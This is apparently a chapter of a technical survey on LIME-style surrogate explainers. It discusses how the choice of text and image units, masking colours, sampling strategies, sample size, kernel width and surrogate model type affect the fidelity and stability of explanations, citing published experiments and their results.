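In text, a word is a natural unit that software can actually remove, but removing random words often leaves a text that no one would write. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every normal sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer if the verb is missing, as when "was" is deleted from "The food was nice". An explanation built on such deletions would describe how the classifier handles broken sentences, which may never occur in use.

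To see whether this happens in practice, they ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They did the same after removing one random sentence from each passage, and again after removing the same number of words at random. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another, was 4.1 between the originals and the passages missing a sentence, and 8.6 between the originals and the passages missing scattered words.

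In a second test, a random forest classified texts as altered or original using these lists of numbers. It did much better when five words were missing than when a sentence was missing, and with a missing sentence it was often close to chance. This held for Wikipedia, newspaper articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments, and for three of four language models. With the fourth, RoBERTa, the forest still often detected a missing sentence.

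Sentences also leave fewer combinations to test than words do. The passages in this data set average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which gives roughly $2.8 \times 10^{41}$ combinations of words but about 34 of sentences. Twenty queries cover more than half of the sentence combinations.

Rychener and colleagues built an explainer called GUTEK that scores sentences and compared it with LIME on a benchmark called QUACKIE. The black box decides whether a passage answers a question, and an explanation counts as correct if it picks out the sentence with the answer. For one of the two black boxes, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 with ten queries. LIME, with its word scores added up by sentence, scored 37.7 with ten queries and 58.0 with a hundred.

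The size of that gap is weak evidence of the effect of the choice of unit alone. The benchmark always treats a sentence as the correct answer, which suits GUTEK, and assumes that the black box relied on that sentence. Unlike LIME, GUTEK removes as few sentences as possible when it samples, and it doesn't weight its copies. LIME's default of 5,000 copies is also far above a hundred, although Rychener and colleagues report that GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 copies on a random subset.

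The better unit depends partly on what the reader needs. For a negative film review, the word and sentence explanations both included "worst", but only the sentence showed that it referred to the villain, not the screenplay. Words are quicker to take in. Rychener and colleagues suggest using words for short texts, such as tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend on one another. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to sentences instead of word fragments when explaining the output of large language models, because deleting fragments breaks the grammar.

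### Dividing an image into segments

Images have no spaces to split at, so an algorithm has to draw the segment boundaries. Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed how these boundaries affect LIME's coefficients. They showed that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, each coefficient approaches the average output with the segment minus the average without it, as in the two-word example with equal weights.

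They applied this result to a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, using black to cover hidden segments. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If the shape crosses $p$ segments, the detector outputs 1 only when all $p$ are visible, and each of them gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. Runs of LIME on a handwritten digit matched these predictions.

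Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly. The shares are equal, but their total falls from 1 for two segments to 0.75 for three and about 0.31 for five. The same shape therefore looks less important when the algorithm cuts it into more pieces. A segment that contains only a sliver of the shape also gets as much credit as one that contains most of it.

For a linear model, the coefficient of a segment is a sum over its pixels:

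$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the segment, $\lambda_u$ is the model's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that replaces it. Large segments can hide detail because pixels that raise the score cancel those that lower it. Real networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui found some of the same behaviour in them. For 1,000 photographs, they summed integrated gradients, a pixel-level measure of influence computed from a network's gradients, over each segment and compared the five highest-scoring segments with LIME's top five for the Inception v3 network. The overlap (shared segments divided by all segments on either list) averaged 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice.

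The document study by Telnoff and colleagues makes it possible to separate the number of units from their meaning. They explained a network's classifications of invoices, budgets and forms, covering segments in black. They measured consistency between runs, $R^2$ and insertion. To measure insertion, they started with a fully covered page, uncovered the segments from most to least important, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence returned. A higher insertion score is better.

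| Units | Consistency | $R^2$ | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| A grid of 4 × 4 rectangles | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes plus the background as one unit | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid for the background | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Sixteen rectangles placed regardless of the page's content were the most consistent units and had nearly the same $R^2$ as text boxes, so much of the advantage over superpixels on these two measures may come from having few units. Text boxes did clearly better on insertion, which suggests that meaningful units help LIME find the parts that matter. They also exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes printed on the documents, a known flaw of the data set that superpixels often obscured.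 Treating the whole background as one unit (fifth row) gave the highest $R^2$ in the study but one of the worst insertion scores, so the measures can disagree.

Photographs need another source of meaningful boundaries. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, take them from Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, works as follows:

1. Segment Anything outlines everything it can find, including parts of objects.
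2. The software discards outlines that contain fewer than 500 pixels.
3. It arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car door becomes a branch of the car, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment.
4. LIME scores the large segments.
5. If the user wants more detail, the software splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

Knab and colleagues report that DSEG-LIME beat other segmentation methods on several quality measures for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tree only partly avoids the choice between readable and detailed units, because a large segment whose parts cancel out gets a low score and the software never splits it. Knab and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the network works. For example, a network might recognise dogs by the texture of their fur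 rather than by their outline.

Users can also draw the boundaries themselves. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets them outline a skin lesion or a car before an algorithm divides up the image, because automatic superpixels work poorly with noise and partly hidden objects. This adds expert knowledge, but it takes time for every image and lets the user's idea of what matters shape the explanation that is supposed to test it. Switching to a different algorithm takes less effort. In a case study with biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that three alternatives suited LIME better than Quickshift with its usual settings. The best of them cuts images into small, even pieces, which may be a poor choice where the important features are large and irregular.

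### What to put in place of a missing segment

Covering an image segment with its average colour, as LIME does, often hides very little. A segment of sky covered with its average blue still looks like sky, and neighbouring segments covered with slightly different colours preserve the outlines of objects. If a segment has only one colour, covering it changes nothing, so two different vectors give the same image and the mapping is no longer one-to-one.

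The colour used to hide parts of an image can change a model's prediction. Sokol and Flach showed this with a photograph that Inception v3 classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 78% when they used average colours, but it fell to 56% with a different random colour for each segment and to 15% with black.

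Sokol and Flach then ran a larger test on ImageNet photographs, dividing each into between 5 and 40 segments and trying 11 ways of covering them. For each number of covered segments, they drew 100 random patterns and recorded how far the probability of the original class moved. It moved least when segments were covered with their average colour. The gap between this method and the others grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is more likely to have a uniform colour. The other methods, including black, white, red and random colours, were hard to tell apart. They conclude that explainers should avoid the average colour.

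The network may react to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covers, so a bigger change in probability does not prove that a colour removes information cleanly. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes an earlier run on the same dog in which covering all but one segment in black made the network favour "Siberian husky" at 59%. The network still identified a similar breed, so the fall in the probability of "Eskimo dog" overstates how much the black patches hid.

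Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models shows why no fixed colour is neutral. With black, the replacement value $\bar{\xi}_u$ is 0, so a segment that is already black gets a coefficient of 0 regardless of how much weight the model gives it. With the average colour, a segment gets 0 if the model weights all its pixels equally, because their differences from the average sum to zero. LIME would then assign no importance to a region even if its overall brightness determined the model's output.

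Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Sokol and Flach (2024) question that explanation because covering snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The objection is sound, but it implies that LIME would understate the effect of snow and gives no reason to think that LIME invented it. White would also be a poor covering colour for this photograph, even though it performed as well as black on average in the larger test.

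A more natural way to remove a segment is to fill it with a plausible background or cover it with another object. Both are hard to automate unless each segment is a complete object. Filling in a background also changes what the explanation measures. It now shows how the network's output differs between the dog and, say, an empty lawn, rather than whether the output depends on the dog at all. Tables have the same problem. To switch off "self-employed", the software has to substitute another category, and the coefficient depends on which one.

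## Sampling: which inputs the black box is asked about

Once a surrogate explainer has its units, it chooses the inputs on which to run the black box. These inputs and their weights define the neighbourhood of the explained input, where the local surrogate should match the black box. The explainer can keep the neighbourhood small by generating only nearby inputs, or by generating inputs from everywhere and giving distant ones little weight when it fits the surrogate.

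*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that no single neighbourhood size is right and proposes that users compare explanations over a range of sizes. A simple surrogate fits a small neighbourhood more easily, but one that still fits a large neighbourhood applies to more cases.

### Three aims that conflict

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with less than ten years of work experience, including a 22-year-old who has worked for one year. A sampler should generate altered copies of this applicant that stay close to the original, cross the decision boundary (the line between refusal and acceptance), and resemble real people.

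Copies of the 22-year-old applicant with one to three years in work are close to the original, but the model rejects them all, so a surrogate trained on them can't learn what would change the decision. The model accepts a copy with ten years in work, but a 22-year-old with that much experience would have started at 12. Raising the copy's age to 31 makes it realistic but moves it even further from the applicant.

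*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) calls these properties locality, diversity and distribution alignment. Diversity requires samples to explore every nearby boundary, not just cross one. A sampler that always returned the original input would have perfect locality and distribution alignment, but its samples would be useless for training the surrogate.

| Sampler | Close to the input? | Crosses the boundary? | Resembles real data? |
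|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | Rarely, with many columns | Only by luck | Often not, because it changes each column separately |
| Mixup | Partly | Usually, if the data contain other classes | Partly |
| Growing spheres | Only as close as the boundary is | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Existing records only (SLISE) | Not necessarily | If the records do | Yes |
| Generative model (POMELO) | Adjustable | Often | Mostly |

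### Noise and blends

The simplest sampler for tables adds normal noise to each column, with the spread taken from the whole data set. LIME samples roughly like this when a user stops it from recoding numbers into ranges. In the bLIMEy paper, Sokol and colleagues describe the noise as centred on the explained input, but Laugel and colleagues, whose 2018 criticism of LIME's sampler is discussed below, describe it as centred on the average of the data, which is the software's default. The difference matters for an unusual applicant, because most samples drawn with the default will resemble the average applicant more than the one who wants an explanation.

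Noise also produces fewer close copies as the number of columns grows. For an applicant who is average in every respect, 39% of copies fall within a total distance of one standard deviation when there are two independent columns. With ten, the share is about one in 5,800, so a run of 5,000 copies will often contain none that close.

Mixup blends the explained input with a randomly chosen real record:

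$$z = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\,x_i$$

Here $x$ is the explained input, $x_i$ is the other record, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, blending the 22-year-old with a 52-year-old who has worked for 31 years gives a 31-year-old who has worked for ten. This copy is plausible and crosses the boundary. Mixup keeps age and years of work roughly consistent because it moves both towards the values of the same real person. It works less well if the data form separate groups, since a blend of a student and a pensioner may not resemble any real person.

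Sokol and colleagues compared four samplers on the Iris data set, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. The samplers were normal noise, a truncated version that cuts off extreme values, mixup, and a version of normal sampling that searches for another class. Each generated 150 points around the same flower, and the black box was a random forest. The first two samplers had difficulty reaching the nearest class boundary because the flower was far from all the boundaries. A sample that stops short of the boundary contains only one class, so the surrogate has no boundary to learn. If the black box outputs probabilities, the sample must at least include points with clearly different probabilities.

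Sokol and colleagues also note that the samples had far more points in some classes than in others, an imbalance that the surrogate's training has to correct for. Their comparison consists of plots around one flower, without fidelity scores, so it shows that ordinary noise can fail but not how often. They expect such failures to be common in data with many columns, where an input is often far from every boundary.

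### Sampling at the boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* that LIME's weights do not make its explanations local enough. A feature that matters throughout the data can hide one that matters only near the explained input. They illustrate this with 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moons and a random forest as the black box. LIME's boundaries had similar slopes for three different points, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one.

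Their alternative, Local Surrogate, takes its samples from around the nearest boundary:

1. It generates points in a sphere around the explained input and enlarges the sphere until the black box gives one of them a different class.
2. It takes the closest such point as the new centre.
3. It draws the training points evenly from a second sphere around that centre and runs the black box on them.
4. It fits the surrogate to the results.

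Laugel and colleagues tested it by drawing new points from a small sphere around each explained input and measuring how well the surrogate separated the black box's two classes there. They used AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random pair of points, one from each class, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the four real data sets, the sphere's radius was 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest record.

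| Data set | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Giving distant points less weight almost eliminated the gap on the half-moons, which have two columns, but barely helped on the real data sets, which have many more. This is consistent with the calculation for noise, because a narrow kernel helps only if the sample contains nearby points to emphasise.

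Sokol and colleagues reject this comparison because Laugel's team ran LIME without its recoding into ranges. Laugel and colleagues write that they used the library's default settings unless they mention otherwise, and they never mention ranges. But their plots support the objection, because they show LIME's boundaries as slanted straight lines. A surrogate whose only inputs are whether each value is inside a range can't produce a slanted line.

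The objection limits the result to LIME on raw numbers, but LIME would probably not have done well in this test with ranges either. With ranges, the surrogate gives the same output for every point that falls in all the same ranges as the explained input. If the whole test sphere lies inside those ranges, the surrogate can't rank the points and scores an AUC of 0.5. The test also can't assess a surrogate for an input whose nearest boundary lies outside the test sphere, because AUC requires points from both classes. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that too small a radius is a problem.

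Boundary sampling does nothing to keep samples realistic. For the 22-year-old, the shortest route to acceptance is to raise the years in work without changing the age, so the second sphere would be full of people who started work as children. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) also notes that Laugel's method still relies on random perturbation, so its explanations can vary between runs. Searching for the boundary also uses queries before the surrogate has any training data.

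A later method, US-LIME, generates samples and keeps those near both the input and the decision boundary. It judges closeness to the boundary by how uncertain the black box's class probabilities are. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that US-LIME still picks from a distribution fixed in advance. It proposes a method that looks for samples that are close to the input and would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients.

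### Using only existing records

Explanations built on unrealistic samples can misrepresent how a model treats real cases. SLISE, the method in *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023), avoids artificial samples. It runs the black box on every record in a data set, then looks for a linear model that reproduces the black box's output exactly for the explained input and matches it for as many other records as possible.

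SLISE counts a record as matched if the gap $r_i$ between the black box's output and the linear model's is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $S$ is the set of matched records, $n$ is the number of all records and $\alpha$ is the list of coefficients, SLISE minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \left( \frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2 \right) + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

Each matched record lowers the total, so minimising it usually favours solutions with more matches. The last term penalises large coefficients and pushes weak ones to zero. For images, SLISE adds a second penalty that spreads weight over neighbouring pixels. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the software first solves an easy version of the problem and then gradually makes it harder.

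The resulting neighbourhood does not depend on distance. A 50-year-old applicant belongs to the 22-year-old's neighbourhood if the same linear model predicts both their scores. Someone who wants to know about similar applicants may find this odd, though a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the explanation more local.

Real records matter most when the data must follow strict rules. Björklund and colleagues explain a black box that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that form after proton collisions. Changing pixels at random in an image of a jet adds or removes particles and can break the conservation of energy. The black box learned only from jets that obey physical laws, so its outputs on such images reveal little about how it classifies real jets.

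The choice of records also changes which question the explanation answers. Björklund and colleagues used SLISE to explain why a network classified a handwritten digit as a 2. When they used records of all the digits, the explanation emphasised the horizontal stroke at the bottom. When they used only 2s and 3s, it shifted towards the pixels that separate those two digits. To check the first explanation, they gave the network an image containing only a horizontal line at the bottom, and it assigned a 66.3% probability to the digit 2. This result supports the explanation, although it relies on the kind of artificial image SLISE is meant to avoid.

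Björklund and colleagues compared SLISE with LIME and SHAP on data about cars, film reviews, digits and jets, running each method 100 times. To measure fidelity, they gave LIME and SHAP 10,000 samples per explanation. At the explained input, LIME's surrogate was sometimes further from the black box than a single linear model fitted to the whole data set, while SLISE and SHAP match the black box there by construction. As expected, SLISE's surrogates also came within 0.1 of the black box's output on more of the other records than any other method's, since SLISE searches for the surrogate that matches the most records. In a test that altered the features each explanation ranked highest, SLISE did about as well as the others, and only SLISE consistently found the right pixels in the jet images.

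SLISE needs few queries because the black box scores each record only once and the software can reuse the scores for every later explanation. But the user needs a suitable data set, though not the true labels. SLISE's explanations varied between runs when there were few records relative to the number of features, as in the car and digit data.

### Generating realistic copies

A generative model can produce new inputs that resemble real ones. Earlier extensions of LIME used such models to fill in missing segments of an image. POMELO instead changes the whole image, so that features that occur together also change together. LIME hides each segment independently, with a probability of one half, so if a person's hair covers ten segments, all of it disappears in only one copy in 1,024 on average.

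One of POMELO's two samplers uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and back without loss:

1. The flow converts the original photograph into a list $z$.
2. The sampler draws a second list $z^*$ at random, which corresponds to another plausible photograph.
3. It blends the two lists, using a separate random proportion for each number. The proportions average one half.
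4. The flow converts the blend back into a photograph.

This resembles mixup, except that it blends faces in the flow's internal representation, where a halfway point is more likely to produce a believable face than laying one face over another. The other sampler uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. It adds noise to the photograph reversibly, then makes small random deviations while removing the noise.

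Because every segment changes a little, ones and zeros no longer describe a copy. POMELO gives each segment $s_i$ a value between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{D(x[s_i],\, \tilde{x}[s_i])}{\max_v D(x[s_i],\, v)}$$

Here $x[s_i]$ and $\tilde{x}[s_i]$ are the segment's pixels in the original and in the copy, and $D$ adds up the differences between them. The denominator is the largest possible difference, so 1 means the segment is unchanged.

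Ademi and colleagues tested the samplers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The black box was a ResNet18 network that sorted 64 × 64-pixel portraits into four hair colours and "bald", with 91% accuracy on validation images. They analysed up to 5,000 portraits and normally generated 800 copies of each. To score realism, they compared the network's internal responses to 20 copies of each portrait with its responses to training images. A lower score means the copies more closely resemble the training images.

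| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| POMELO, normalizing flow | 398 |
| Unaltered validation portraits | 413 |
| POMELO, diffusion model | 415 |
| Segments filled in by a diffusion model | 418 |
| Segments covered with their average colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments covered in grey | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 640 |
| Segments covered in black | 717 |
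| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a photograph of a truck resembles a portrait more than a portrait with black patches does. The patches also biased the results by pushing the network towards "black hair". Copies made with average colours look nearly as realistic as POMELO's, but they stay so close to the original that they rarely change the predicted class. The diffusion sampler produced the most varied classes. The flow scored better than real portraits, which may mean its blends drift towards typical faces.

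More realistic samples did not clearly make the explanations more faithful. Ademi and colleagues removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Each sampler tended to do best when the test replaced pixels the same way the sampler did, so they declined to draw firm conclusions from the test. POMELO's explanations, especially those made with the flow, overlapped more with human-drawn outlines of the hair. But overlap measures agreement with human expectations, and a faithful explanation would highlight other areas if the network relied on something other than the hair.

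When the sampler changes features together, the explanation can highlight features the network doesn't use. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, the sampler would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the network used only the hair. Ademi and colleagues accept that POMELO explains "the model and the underlying data distribution together" and suggest using it to find misleading correlations. A user would still need another test to learn whether the network relies on the eyes.

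POMELO was about as stable as LIME with black or grey patches. Patches of average colour gave explanations roughly ten times as stable, probably because they alter the image so little. On a computer with a powerful graphics card, generating 1,000 copies took about 2 seconds with LIME's simple patches, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. The samplers also need the black box's training data or something similar, which an outside auditor may not have.

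### Why repeated runs differ

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) separates three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random sample, settings such as the sample size and the width of the neighbourhood, and differences in how trustworthy explanations are across inputs. Only the random sample makes explanations differ between two runs with the same settings on the same input. For tables, this source of uncertainty includes the random values that LIME draws inside ranges.

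Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations of the same case differ between runs, using a data set of breast tumours with 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied.

The Lasso step in LIME contributes to this. Zhou and colleagues built a formula with three independent inputs and no noise, $t = x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$. With 1,000 samples, the Lasso picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. Random sampling can easily reverse the order of two features with similar coefficients, so an explanation with room for only one of them may leave out the one with the larger coefficient.

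### Choosing the number of samples

More samples reduce this variation. As a rule, the random error in a coefficient shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many queries. S-LIME uses this relationship to decide when to stop:

1. It starts with a set number of samples, such as 1,000, and runs the Lasso.
2. Whenever the Lasso is about to pick a feature, S-LIME tests whether the best candidate would probably still beat the runner-up on a fresh sample.
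3. If the test passes, it continues. If not, it estimates the sample size it needs, generates more samples and starts again.
4. It stops testing at a fixed maximum, because two equally important features would otherwise keep it running indefinitely.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$n' = n \left( \frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p} \right)^2$$

where $n$ is the current sample size, $Z_\alpha$ is the test score needed to pass and $Z_p$ is the score obtained. If 1,000 samples give a score of 0.84 and the test requires 1.64, S-LIME needs about 3,800.

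Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times on each of several cases and compared the chosen features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two runs share by the number that either run chose. When only the first feature is compared, the average index is the share of pairs of runs that chose the same one.

| Black box and data | Sample limit for S-LIME | First feature: LIME, S-LIME | Top five: LIME, S-LIME |
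|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tumours | 10,000 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.85 |
| Neural network, tumours | 10,000 | 0.73, 1.00 | 0.55, 1.00 |
| Support-vector machine, tumours | 100,000 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.67 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, first patient | 100,000 | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.26, 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, second patient | 100,000 | 0.31, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.78 |

The sepsis network used 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so LIME had 600 features to choose from. LIME always had 1,000 samples, so the table doesn't show that S-LIME would beat LIME with the same number of samples. S-LIME's contribution is detecting when 1,000 samples are too few. In a broader test on 50 tumours with the random forest, the gain was also smaller, with agreement on the top five features rising only from 0.80 to 0.84.

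Querying the black box many times can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that 5,000 queries to an image network took about ten minutes. At that speed, 100,000 queries would take more than three hours. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the black box takes up most of LIME's time, so a larger sample may be impractical for an application that needs quick answers.

Theory offers little practical guidance on the sample size. For images, the sample size at which Garreau and Mardaoui can guarantee stable coefficients grows with the seventh power of the number of segments, so doubling the segments multiplies it by at least 128. The sample size required for a guarantee in *GLIME* (2023) grows by a factor of more than 16 with each additional unit. Both sample sizes are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. Both also rise steeply as the neighbourhood narrows, so with a fixed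 number of queries, staying closer to the input makes stability harder to guarantee.

### Reporting the uncertainty

An explainer can also show how uncertain its coefficients are. BayLIME and BayesLIME both use Bayesian regression, which gives each coefficient a range of plausible values. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5 for debts and 0.2 to 0.4 for income, a lender can't tell from the sample which matters more.

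*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) uses such ranges to estimate how many more queries an explanation needs. The user starts with a small sample and states how narrow the range should be. If 200 samples give a range 0.4 wide and the user wants 0.1, the square-root rule means the total has to rise 16-fold, to 3,200. The user can then decide whether the narrower range is worth another 3,000 queries.

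BayLIME can also use prior knowledge about the coefficients, which Knab and colleagues list as a way to increase stability. A strong prior pulls every run towards the same coefficients, so the runs agree even if the prior is wrong.

None of these methods corrects a poorly chosen neighbourhood or an unsuitable surrogate. With more samples, the coefficients settle on the best fit for the neighbourhood the sampler defines. The two-word example gave B a weight of zero even though it covered every possible combination. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features might not suit their sepsis network, even though S-LIME made the network's explanations much more stable.

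### What a fixed seed does

A random seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. With the same seed, data, settings and software version, an explainer draws the same sample and returns the same explanation. Sokol and colleagues write that because the sampling is random, fixing the seed is the only way to make explanations reproducible. That is true of random samplers, but a short text has few enough combinations of words for software to test them all. Zhou and colleagues describe a deterministic version of LIME that uses clusters of training records instead of random samples. It needs access to the training data and works less well when few records are near the input being explained.

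Fixing the seed requires no extra queries and lets an auditor reproduce exactly what a lender showed an applicant. It makes the explanation repeatable but does not make it accurate. In the random-forest experiment on tumours, two runs of LIME agreed on the most important feature 61% of the time. A fixed seed would raise this to 100%, but chance would still partly determine which feature came first. An auditor can see how much the ranking depends on the sample by rerunning the explainer with 20 other seeds, which takes 20 times as many queries.

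## Explanation generation: turning answers into a model or rule

After sampling, an explainer has a list of inputs and the black box's output for each. The remaining choices are how much weight to give each sample, which output to imitate and what kind of simple model to fit. The kind of model limits which questions the explanation can answer.

| What the explainee receives | Question it answers | For a refused loan |
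|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | How much did this matter? | The applicant's debts raised the probability of refusal by 0.3 |
| A rule | Under what conditions does the model give this result? | It refuses people who earn under 40,000 and owe over 10,000 |
| A counterfactual | Why A and not B? | It would have accepted the applicant with debts of 10,000 or less |

A linear surrogate gives coefficients. A decision tree gives rules, counterfactuals and importance scores. The importance scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a unit raised or lowered the output.

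### What the surrogate learns to predict

LIME fits a regression to the probability of one class. If the black box returns only a class, the surrogate has to be a classifier. Users can also convert probabilities into classes, but this loses information, since refusal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "refuse". However, a classifier focuses on what changes the decision, while a regression's coefficients may reflect movements between 0.95 and 0.99 that change nothing for the applicant.

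A surrogate regression on one class compares it with all the others combined. Suppose an image network gives "tabby" a probability of 0.40. As Sokol and Flach point out, a surrogate for that class alone can't show whether another class scored higher or whether many classes share the remaining 0.60.

Subtracting the coefficients of two linear surrogates can still answer "why A and not B?" If both are least-squares fits with the same samples, weights and units, the result is the same as fitting one surrogate to the difference between the two class probabilities. For example, if a segment gets 0.30 for "tabby" and 0.25 for "tiger cat", it contributes 0.05 to the difference in favour of "tabby". For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients are linear in the model in this way when the sample is large. The subtraction fails if LIME selects different units for each class, because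 some coefficients are missing.

### Kernel width

The kernel width determines how local the surrogate is. If the kernel is very wide, all samples count about equally and the surrogate has to describe the black box everywhere. If it is very narrow, only near-copies of the input carry weight. In tabular data, those copies fall in the same range as the input for every feature, so the units never vary and the surrogate can only output a constant.

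Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what happens between these extremes when the black box is itself linear. They assumed normally distributed samples and units based on quartile ranges. With enough samples, their formula for the coefficient of column $j$ amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

Here $a_j$ is the black box's slope for the column. $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of the column among samples inside the explained input's range, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the same average among samples outside it. A column that the black box doesn't use has a slope of zero and correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But a column it does use can also get a coefficient of zero if the two averages are equal.

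For example, suppose a lender's score rises by one point for every 1,000 of income. Incomes average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, so one of the quartile ranges runs from 40,000 to about 46,700. An applicant earns 45,000. The formula gives:

| Kernel width | Coefficient for "income between 40,000 and 46,700" |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | +1.3 |
| 6,900 | 0 |
| 4,000 | −1.9 |

The lender's model favors higher income equally in all three rows. As with uneven sampling, the sign depends on whether samples below the range or above it have more total weight. The widest kernel gives more weight to those below, while the narrowest gives more to incomes just above 46,700, which are close to the applicant's own.

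Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the cancellation by simulation. Their black box was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignored eight other columns. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two columns matter equally. At a width of 0.53, only the second of these coefficients vanished. They advise against reading much into the size of coefficients and found no principled way to choose the width. Even though the black box was linear, the surrogate's output at the explained input also generally had an error that more samples would not remove.

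Their kernel measures distance between actual values, whereas LIME's released software by default compares the vectors of ones and zeros. Under that default, a sample above the range gets the same weight as one below it, so changing the kernel width can't favour one side over the other for a linear model. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default and proved that its coefficients are proportional to the true ones when the black box is linear, the case that least needs a surrogate. For models that predict one value in each region of the data, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that can make the explanation misleading.

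### A line or a tree

In the two-word example, the black box scored the four possible texts 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and no linear surrogate could match them all. A tree with two levels can:

- If A is present, the output is 0.9 with B and 0.7 without it.
- If A is absent, the output is 0.3 with B and 0.5 without it.

The tree can treat B differently in its two branches. A formula can do the same if it has an extra term for the two words together:

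$$g(z') = 0.5 + 0.2\,z'_A - 0.2\,z'_B + 0.4\,z'_A z'_B$$

Either way, an exact match requires four numbers for four texts. With $d$ words, a complete tree has $2^d$ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten words and too many to read. If the reader wants only one split, the best tree outputs 0.8 when A is present and 0.4 when it is absent. The equal-weight line gives the same outputs, so the explanation again leaves out B.

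In the bLIMEy paper, Sokol and colleagues compared a linear surrogate with a tree surrogate on two interlocking half-moons of points, one blue and one red. The black box was a random forest, and both surrogates predicted its probability of "blue" near one point from the raw coordinates. The linear surrogate had coefficients of −1.10 for the horizontal axis and 0.69 for the vertical axis, so its predicted probability of blue fell towards the right and rose towards the top. It misclassified part of the red half-moon, and its outputs could fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

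The tree instead gave a rule that predicts blue if the horizontal value is at most 0.265 or the vertical value is above 0.609. These splits closely followed the forest's nearby boundary. The published rule for red starts at 0.295 on the horizontal axis, which leaves a thin strip that neither rule covers.

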